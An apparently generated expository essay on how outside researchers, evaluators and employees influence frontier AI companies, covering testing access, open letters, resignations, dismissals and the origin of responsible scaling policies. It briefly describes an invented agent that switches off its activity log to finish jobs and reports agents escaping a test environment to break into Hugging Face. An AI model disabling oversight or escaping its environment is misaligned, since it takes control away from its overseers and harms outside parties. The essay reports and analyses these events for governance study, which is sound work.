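# Engagement between AI companies and researchers as a way of governing AI

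## Who engages with whom, and how it could change a company's decisions

One way to govern AI is for outside researchers to deal directly with a company and try to change how it builds and releases its models. They test the models, propose safety policies, take the company's grants, join its staff or help word its public promises. Most of these dealings are not required by law, and the company can usually limit or end them. The practice developed while a handful of companies were building the most capable models and legislatures had passed few rules for them. In late 2026, most outside checking of American models still depended on it.

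### The parties

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, includes both firms that train a model from scratch and firms that significantly extend an existing one, for example by training it further or giving it tools. These companies employ safety researchers, who test models before release, study why they misbehave and build safeguards. These researchers see far more than outsiders do and can object before managers decide, but they also answer to the managers whose plans they may have to criticise.

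Academics outside the companies study released models, develop testing methods and sometimes share their subject expertise with a company. For specialist evaluators, testing is their main work. One of them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), measures what AI agents can do on a computer by themselves and assesses whether their developers might lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a great deal of free model access that the companies provide.

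Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its *About Apollo* lists a test of OpenAI's o1 model before the model's release in 2024 and evaluations for all the major companies in 2025. Apollo used to be a non-profit project like METR, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It now has investors and a product team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. It wants its first customers to include companies at the frontier of agent development, so it may sell to a company that it also evaluates.

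Governance research groups work on rules and institutions. GovAI, for example, studies how developers should decide what to release, what governments could require of them, and what states might agree on. Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its alumni have taken jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in government.

Governments also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their public release. Its American counterpart, long known as CAISI and recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published in La Nación in November 2026, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British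 figure, and reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

People move between all these places. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, once led the governance team at OpenAI. Because of such moves, someone who made a case at a research group may later be in the company meeting where the decision is made. The moves also make it harder to say who is outside the companies.

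### Why researchers and governments went to the companies

Researchers need data, logs and access to models to evaluate AI systems. Frontier companies hold nearly all of this, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), so they largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret the results.

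An outsider who knows which test to run still needs the means to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates "design authority", the power to decide what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test requires. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues also examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. That result is partly built into the definitions, which count an evaluator as less independent if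 it needs a provider's goodwill to keep testing. Still, the dependence is real in practice, and researchers in Oxford or Berkeley also have to ask a company for access to an unreleased model.

Some tests are too large for most outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few organisations outside the major companies can run that experiment at full scale, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside assessors to criticise the method and results.

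Governments lacked laws as well as machines, so they relied on voluntary agreements. Under President Biden, American companies agreed to share details of their models with the new testing centre at NIST, the federal standards agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the public still could not read it. The accord that companies signed at the White House later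 that month was also voluntary.

Governments have slowly begun to introduce binding rules. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits, starting in 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets the state recognise independent evaluators but does not make any developer hire one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came somewhat earlier, in 2025, calls for independent outside assessors under specified conditions, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. So for most of the period in which researchers were working out how to test these models, they could get access only by asking the companies.

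### Six routes

People other than researchers can also put pressure on a company. Cihon, Schuett and Baum discuss nine kinds of actor in a paper summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*: managers, workers, investors, business partners and competitors (counted as one), industry consortia, non-profits, the public, the media and governments. A researcher's finding often reaches managers through one of the others, such as a reporter or a worried investor. The table includes only routes where researchers themselves contribute something to the exchange.

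| Route | What the researcher supplies | What the company supplies | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and shared norms | Papers, descriptions of a danger, a view of what good practice looks like | Staff who read the work and attend the same workshops | What staff think acceptable; which risks they study |
| Pressure from staff | Inside knowledge and a readiness to object, sign a letter or resign | Jobs, internal channels for complaint, a reputation to protect | A project, a contract, the rules on speaking out |
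| Policy proposals | A draft rule, such as "if a model can do this, apply that safeguard" | The decision to adopt the rule, edit it and later revise it | The company's published safety policy |
| Testing | Methods, skilled people, a second opinion | Models, documents, computing time, sometimes payment | A safeguard, a test procedure, a release date |
| Money | Research time, expertise, a good name | Grants, contracts, free use of models | What the company knows; also what researchers choose to study |
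| Public commitments | Draft wording, and later a check on whether the company kept its word | A signature and a public promise | What outsiders can hold the company to |

The money row differs from the others. A grant may fund research that changes a company's decisions, but it can just as easily give the company influence over the people it pays.

In practice, these routes combine. A proposal may start as an academic paper, reach a company through a new employee and become a signed commitment two years later. By then, many people will believe they came up with it.

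### One finding, from start to finish

The following case is invented, but parts of it are based on contract terms OpenAI has published. The numbered stops mark where the company can halt the process.

Northgate, a frontier AI company, is about to release an agent that writes and runs software. It invites a four-person non-profit to test the agent for two weeks. It could have invited nobody (stop 1), which is the easiest way to avoid an awkward finding. It could also have invited the group but given it an older version, hidden the model's written reasoning, and allowed four days instead of fourteen. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting access in this way and demanding results at very short notice. If the group had tested the agent uninvited, Northgate could have closed the group's accounts or threatened to sue.

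The testers sign a confidentiality agreement and start work. On the ninth day one of them, Ines, notices that when the agent's activity log slows a job down, the agent sometimes switches the log off and continues the job. She sends Northgate's safety team a write-up with forty examples. The team could avoid acting on it without anyone at Northgate having to say no, either by replying that her test was unrealistic or by asking for more runs until her access expires (stop 2).

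Even if the safety team accepts that the flaw is real, it still has to persuade the product managers, whose decision matters most to the people who will use the agent. The managers can add a sentence about logging to the system card, the document a company publishes alongside a new model to describe its tests and risks. They can add Ines's test to the set that every later model must pass. They can retrain the agent, which would take three weeks and delay the launch until after a rival's. Or they can ship the agent as it is (stop 3).

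Then Ines wants to publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to submit their research to the company and get written approval before publishing it, and treat whatever they produce by using an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo have both published reports after going through this review. But the company could also refuse approval (stop 4). If Northgate has the same clause and decides to keep the agent for internal use only, Ines's findings stay confidential. The problem predates frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose the "external" assessor, paid it, defined its scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

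If Northgate approves, a bank that was about to buy the agent reads the report and asks for proof that the log stays on, and a regulator writes a letter. Northgate can no longer stop either of them. If it refuses, the bank buys the agent and the regulator never learns there was anything to ask about. Ines can take the matter to more senior people at Northgate, but she has almost no other options. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends also letting evaluators escalate to government bodies when other mechanisms have failed.

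Some months later Northgate decides whom to invite to test its next model, and it can leave Ines's group off the list (stop 5). The Associated Press made the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI, which can limit the access of the outside firms they promote or stop working with them. Evaluators know this from the start, so the possibility of exclusion has some influence on them even if the company never excludes anyone. Even METR, which takes no money from companies, wrote of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good working relationships with them, and that this shaped both the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for participants, and its willingness to contest redactions.

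### What counts as influence

Say that Northgate retrained the agent. Did Ines change anything?

That depends on what Northgate would have done without her. Perhaps one of its engineers had reported the same fault eleven days earlier and the company had already scheduled the retraining. Her report would then have been accurate and reassuring, but it would have had no governance influence, which means a change in how AI is developed or released that would not have happened without the researchers' involvement. Or perhaps nobody had read the engineer's report until Ines's forty examples gave the safety team evidence to show the product managers. In that case she would have had influence, although she discovered nothing new. If an outsider gets a company to fix a fault in June that it would otherwise have fixed in December, that also counts, as six months of influence.

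An outsider usually cannot tell these histories apart, because the engineer's report is in Northgate's own files. Both parties also have a reason to prefer the flattering version, since evaluators need results to show their funders and a company benefits from appearing to listen.

The test for each episode is whether the company would have acted the same way anyway, and the evidence for judging this varies a lot. The gpt-oss review offers about the best published evidence. OpenAI changed its final procedure after the assessors' comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. The British evidence is weaker. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that safeguards are improving and that the institute works with companies to strengthen them. The institute's work may not explain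 the improvement, though, since companies have their own commercial reasons to stop customers from misusing their models. The American case is hardest to judge. NIST gives "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its testing agreements, but its announcement names no improvement to which the test could be applied.

Changes also come in different degrees, which match the options that Northgate's managers had. The lightest is a changed document, such as the extra sentence in the system card. In a much bigger example, METR's early work prototyped a scheme in which developers tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. A changed document doesn't immediately change the model, but it can matter a great deal later because staff and outsiders can quote it back to the company.

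A practice has changed when people at the company do something differently. For example, Northgate now runs Ines's test on every new model, and OpenAI altered its gpt-oss experiment.

The third degree is a change that made the company give up money or time, such as a late launch, a withdrawn feature, or computing power spent on safety work instead of a product. This is the most convincing sign that an outsider influenced the company, since companies seldom give up either for advice they mean to ignore, though a company may also delay a launch for its own reasons. Public examples are harder to find. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the only change it describes in detail is to a testing method, and it doesn't mention any launch delayed by an outside finding. The amount a company gives up shows how far it changed its plans, but not how much good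 the change did. For example, if a one-line fix would have kept the agent's log switched on, Northgate's customers would have been just as safe without the three-week delay.

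## Open letters, resignations and pressure from employees

A company can decline to invite outside testers, but it needs its own researchers to build models, so those researchers have leverage that outsiders lack. They have used it mostly by signing letters and occasionally by resigning. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviewed such efforts between 2013 and 2019 and tried to explain why some had worked. He counts private talks with decision-makers as activism, along with public campaigns, boycotts and strikes. His "AI community" includes academics, graduate students and campaigners as well as company staff. He analyses them both as experts whom decision-makers might believe and as workers whom employers might struggle to replace.

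### Experts with a common aim

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim, beliefs about a problem and standards for judging evidence. One of Belfield's historical examples is the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped make possible the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Such experts cannot give orders to a government or a company, but they have influence when officials or managers do not understand a problem and trust the experts' account of it.

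Belfield takes five conditions for success from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

1. The issue is both uncertain and prominent, so decision-makers want help with it.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and understand what they and the other parties want. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, for example, could anticipate the positions of national delegations.
3. There is "policy field coherence", meaning that respected numerical data exist, the problem involves technical systems, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions. Researchers could measure how often a model made biased decisions, but not the humanitarian harm from weapons that nobody had deployed.
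4. The experts get involved early, or at a technical stage, before others have settled the terms of the debate.
5. They are credible, and their coalition is more united and more certain of its aims than its rivals.

Belfield thought that AI researchers broadly met all five. In January 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico on safe and beneficial AI led to a research agenda and an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research the same month. The conference helped make AI safety a subject that mainstream researchers could work on and get funding for. The Asilomar conference of January 2017 produced a set of AI principles that several thousand researchers signed, and other groups then published more than a dozen sets of their own. Effects of Asilomar beyond these documents are harder to find, and Belfield does not connect any company's decision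 to it.

He also lists organisations that the AI safety community set up in these years, including OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015 and whose employees now protest about safety.

Experts had a more measurable success with autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013, and by the end of that year the states in the UN forum on conventional weapons had agreed to discuss these weapons. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter about them in 2015. Experts helped put the issue on the international agenda, but had not secured a ban by the time Belfield wrote.

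### Workers who are hard to replace

Belfield's other framework comes from the study of labour. A worker who objects to a company's decision can stay and try to change it, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". Managers take voice more seriously when they fear exit. In this framework, bargaining power is each side's ability to inflict losses on the other if they fail to agree, while avoiding or absorbing its own. Belfield uses five economic factors from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis to judge which side has more power.

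| Factor | Why it matters | Belfield's reading in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | A service that needs constant upkeep suffers quickly in a dispute, and a consumer brand fears bad publicity | Favours staff: Google depends on the public more than Palantir, which serves large clients |
| Structure of bargaining | Unions, contracts and law affect who can speak and at what risk | Favours employers: few unions, and many non-disclosure agreements that bind people after they leave |
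| Technology of production | A company that needs rare skills cannot run on a skeleton crew | Favours staff |
| General economic conditions | Supply and demand determine how easily the company can find replacements | Favours staff, though universities were training more people |
| Commitment to collective action | A threat counts only if people will carry it out | Favours staff: in a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought harmful, against 5% of all tech workers |

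Belfield opens the paper with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers should "vote with their feet" because companies cannot find enough of them. Salaries supported the claim of a shortage, since specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. But nobody had a good count of the people who could replace them, and the estimates Belfield cites range from 22,400 to 300,000 people.

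The clearest test of employee pressure came at Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google's managers had wanted the work, so they probably would not have dropped it without the protest. The signatories were only about 4% of the workforce, but they asked for something their own managers could grant quickly.

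Google's employees won less than it first appeared. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018, but it cited missing government certifications as well as its principles, so staff pressure may not have been decisive. In February 2025, Google deleted the weapons pledge. Hassabis, who had once advised researchers to vote with their feet, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. He and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for leadership in AI.

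In an appendix, Belfield describes employees as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is necessary for any change to the status quo. He suggests that the government and company managers had thought only the two of them needed to agree on military AI. Maven's later history counts against the idea that employees have a veto. Google's staff could keep Google out for a while, but they had no say at Palantir and could not stop their own managers from reconsidering military AI work years after the protest.

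When news of Dragonfly, Google's secret project for a censored Chinese search engine, came out in August 2018, two Google employees wrote to colleagues that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". That November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for full-time workers. Employees at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote letters about their companies' work for US immigration and border agencies, but the letters had no similarly clear result.

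Academics can withhold their labour too. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The boycott soon won a public promise from KAIST not to work on such weapons, but it may not have changed any research, since KAIST said it had never intended to build them.

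### Belfield's forecast and the letters that followed

Belfield expected researchers to keep their access to decision-makers, but he thought the subject would become less new and more political, leaving less room for experts. He left open whether demand for researchers would continue to exceed supply and whether a larger community would stay united. He based this cautious forecast largely on successes and fitted the frameworks to them afterwards. The two open questions have held up better than the forecast, which almost any outcome would have fitted.

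Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading researchers had far outpaced supply, and that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses of six to twelve months to keep some staff from joining rivals.

Employees used this power most forcefully in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for a lack of candour. The Polish outlet RMF24 reported that week, in *Bunt w OpenAI*, that 505 of 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had reportedly promised to hire them all. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. Nearly everything in Belfield's table favoured the staff, who had rare skills, another employer to go to and a common demand. But some newspapers attributed the dismissal to the board's worries about safety. If they were right, the staff defeated an attempt to restrain the company. Employees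 who own shares in a fast-growing company may well want it to keep growing.

In June 2024 a much smaller group of thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names.

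OpenAI's exit paperwork helps to explain why. Departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Belfield had warned in 2020 that non-disclosure agreements could keep people quiet even after they left. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after press reports and before the letter appeared, so the reporters and the former employees who spoke to them deserve the credit. The letter may have had more effect outside the company. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, although many other people had also campaigned for such protection.

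Two years later, far more people signed. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures at one point and later nearly 1,400. Jasmine Wang, who then worked at OpenAI, guessed that the later total was 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

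However, the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing. A letter puts little pressure on a chief executive who has signed it. The Maven signatories had told their employer to stop doing something, whereas the 2026 signatories asked a government to make a general slowdown possible, a request that a company could fully support without changing its plans.

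The statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the growing concern. A second report in Fortune (2026) described a pause in some evaluations. The break-ins alone were reason enough for either pause. Nolan also wrote that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

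### Two resignations and an announcement

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in the week of 7 September 2026. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. In a public post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes. Anthropic's staff did, he thought, but felt they had to win the race because any rival would be less careful.

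He gave up money to say this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. That sacrifice makes him more believable about his own fears, but it is not evidence of misconduct, and he did not claim to have seen any. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was worried about the corners it might cut later. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

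Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. In 2024, people then working at OpenAI had asked for less than this, and had done so anonymously.

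Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR, the non-profit evaluator, when he posted *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September. He explained that Coxon's resignation had prompted him to speak sooner and more fully than he had planned. He argued that companies could not slow down together without political will and protection from antitrust law, and that the political will would not appear while outsiders could not see what went on inside the companies.

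Some researchers who leave an AI company join an organisation that checks such companies, as Benton was doing, and others join a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. He had co-led a safety team that never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, recalls that OpenAI disbanded the team after Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic because it had become much harder to get papers approved at DeepMind. A company that loses researchers to a competitor has a reason to treat others better, but it also loses the employees most likely to object to its future decisions.

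On 12 September, the day after Benton's post, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development and promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do likewise.

Other explanations fit the order of events at least as well as the idea that Anthropic gave way to its staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he was convinced by AI's growing part in building its own successors since about the summer and by the Hugging Face incident. He does not list the resignations, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect, since few chief executives would credit a departing critic with changing their minds. Anthropic's earlier record is stronger evidence against this explanation. The company had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work (Metz and Ghaffary,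 *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Amodei had signed the July statement. Anthropic had even tried a version of the arrangement. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside the company looking for ways that a hostile model could escape control. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes a post in which Altman said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

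Pressure also came from elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, noted that politicians were discussing urgent regulation after the summer's incidents. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as mid-October, and would have to describe its risks to investors.

So the idea is very unlikely to have come from Coxon's post. The resignations could still have influenced the announcement, either by bringing it forward by some weeks or by leading Amodei to promise more than he had intended, such as the evaluators' right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Checking this would require comparing the final text with a draft from before 7 September, which only Anthropic could supply.

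### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, less than a month after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, was trying to get companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. Wang had helped promote the idea of pacing.

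They published their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he suspected that the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

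Wang's case involved an executive's email. In her account, which Financial Express gives in most detail, OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove her access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. All three also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They said they dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their statement that board members and top executives knew of these contacts.

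OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It gave no details, saying it keeps employment matters private. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator.

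Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not shown its evidence and holds the records that would make some of the researchers' claims easy to check, such as those about Wang's requests to the IT department. Both sides could also be partly right, since a company may dismiss a difficult employee for a real breach that it would have forgiven in someone else. Google faced a similar dispute in November 2019, when it dismissed four employees after two years of protests. It accused them of breaking data-security rules, and they said it was punishing them for organising.

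The dispute matters for outside evaluation because an evaluator inside a company needs its staff to explain which logs exist, what an internal code name refers to and which test the company quietly dropped. According to the three researchers, OpenAI was still inventing the rules for the investigation in which Korbak did this work. If employees cannot tell which explanations would count as leaks, the safe course is to answer only what they are asked. The evaluator would then learn little, even with a company badge and laptop. Colleagues have reason to be careful even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because they saw METR's main contact lose his job and do not know what he did.

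OpenAI has legitimate secrets. An employee who passes on a model's design or a private email can do real damage, and a company that distrusts its own staff will probably let in fewer outsiders. Clear written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator and who approves doubtful cases would help with both problems, as would a written explanation when the company alleges a breach. The three researchers asked OpenAI for well-defined procedures and asked it not to use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping its outside partners. The company replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. The Associated Press (2026) placed the episode in a wider pattern of turmoil at AI companies over safety. Shortly before the episode, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that the company allowed him to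 say so.

### Academics who organise from outside

People who do not work for AI companies can criticise them without risking a job there, but they cannot put pressure on them by withdrawing their labour. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI had briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough three days earlier. The signatories, who included Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They believe this harms mathematics, because mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it.

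Under Belfield's first framework, the medallists should have been very persuasive, because no one doubts their expertise and they agreed with each other. But they spoke up late, after the companies had found that famous problems were a good way to show what their models could do. They were also defending their own profession, which makes it easier for a company to treat their view of the harm as a complaint about lost status.

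The mathematicians also had little bargaining power. A company may want them to explain and admire a proof, but it does not need them to confirm one that a computer has checked. They can still refuse to advise the companies or to treat a solved problem as a great achievement, which might matter to a company that solves problems for prestige. It did not matter enough to stop the companies from solving more famous problems that autumn.

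### If AI does the research

Company researchers could lose their power in a similar way. Belfield thought they had power because their skills were rare and a company could not continue with a skeleton crew. If AI agents can write the code and run the experiments, a walkout that would have stopped a laboratory in 2018 might only inconvenience it. The July signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and Amodei thinks progress has been faster since the summer mainly because AI is already helping to build the next generation of AI.

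However, automation could make a few people more powerful, even if most of their colleagues lose influence. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents is responsible for far more work than one who writes the code herself, and in a faster race her employer loses more in the month it takes to replace her.

Most of the available evidence is about the few most sought-after researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google, which had rehired him only two years earlier in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion payment to his start-up. Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, announced a move to Anthropic. Axios described Luke Metz's move to Meta as the latest in a continuing war for talent; he had left OpenAI in 2024 and rejoined it earlier in 2026. These researchers could still choose their employer. But a company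 can bid for ten such people while needing fewer of the thousand who sign letters, and Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves just as the acceleration that Amodei describes was beginning. Better evidence of lost bargaining power would be a fall in pay or hiring for ordinary researchers, or a company that lost a whole team and carried on at the same speed.

OpenAI's dismissal of three well-known safety researchers at once is weak evidence that it needs its staff less, because Google dismissed its four protesters in 2019, when no AI could have done their jobs.

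Belfield's bargaining framework also leaves out the credibility of insiders, which made the 2026 resignations important. Anthropic could surely replace a researcher who had been there for four months, but Coxon had an effect because he had seen the work from inside and people believed him. Automation would not take that credibility away from the researchers who remain, but there would be fewer of them. Benton fears that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. That is easier to imagine in a laboratory where agents do most of the work and only a handful of employees could notice a problem.

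## How researchers' proposals become company safety policies

Employees have a stronger case against a launch if their company has already written down when it would hold a model back. Since 2023 companies have made such promises mainly in frontier safety policies, which are published plans that link dangerous capabilities in their models to the safeguards they will apply. Outside researchers supplied much of the idea. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Two months later Anthropic, the first company to publish one, withdrew its promise to pause.

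### Preparing the ground

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, published by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues in May 2023, argued that developers should test whether a model could do extreme harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone build a weapon, and whether it was inclined to. The results should then affect whether the company continued training the model, whether it released it, how it secured it and what it told outsiders. The paper had 21 authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, at universities, and at non-profits including GovAI and the Alignment Research Center. It reported no new experiment, but it showed people inside and outside the companies agreeing on what to test for before any company had committed itself to act on the results.

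The same month, GovAI surveyed experts to find out how widely they shared such views (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*). It sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from the companies, academia and civil society, and 51 (55%) replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Some 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and hire people to attack their systems. Company staff agreed somewhat more, on average, than the other respondents.

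The GovAI team chose whom to survey, and nearly half of those people did not respond. It was also easy to agree that a laboratory should do something, since respondents did not have to specify details such as how long a launch should wait for an audit. Still, someone drafting a policy that summer could cite the survey to a manager who called dangerous-capability tests a fringe idea. Most of the measures in the survey have since appeared in company policies, and the debate is now about what a company must do when a test finds a dangerous capability.

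### From one policy to twelve

ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, turned the general advice into a type of document it called a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general proposal, but Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in its announcement for "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. ARC Evals had been consulting several parties, and a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary had already discussed the idea in public.

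In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals described a policy under which a developer names a capability that its current protections could not safely handle. The developer tests for early signs of that capability and sets out the protections it would require. If the capability arrives before those protections are in place, the developer pauses. Outsiders must be able to check all this, and the developer should not change the policy hastily or quietly.

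If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the developer could not stop users from getting that help, it would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to lock the weights away as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

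ARC Evals hoped its proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only where tests found danger. It acknowledged that this depended on the tests being good enough. Readers disagreed sharply. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong, lists an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called "RSPs are pauses done right" and one by Simeon Campos called "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Other readers worried that companies would offer the policies in place of regulation. In October ARC Evals edited its proposal to clarify that it did not intend this and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

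| Date | Event | Policies published | Companies that had promised one at Seoul or since |
|---|---|---|---|
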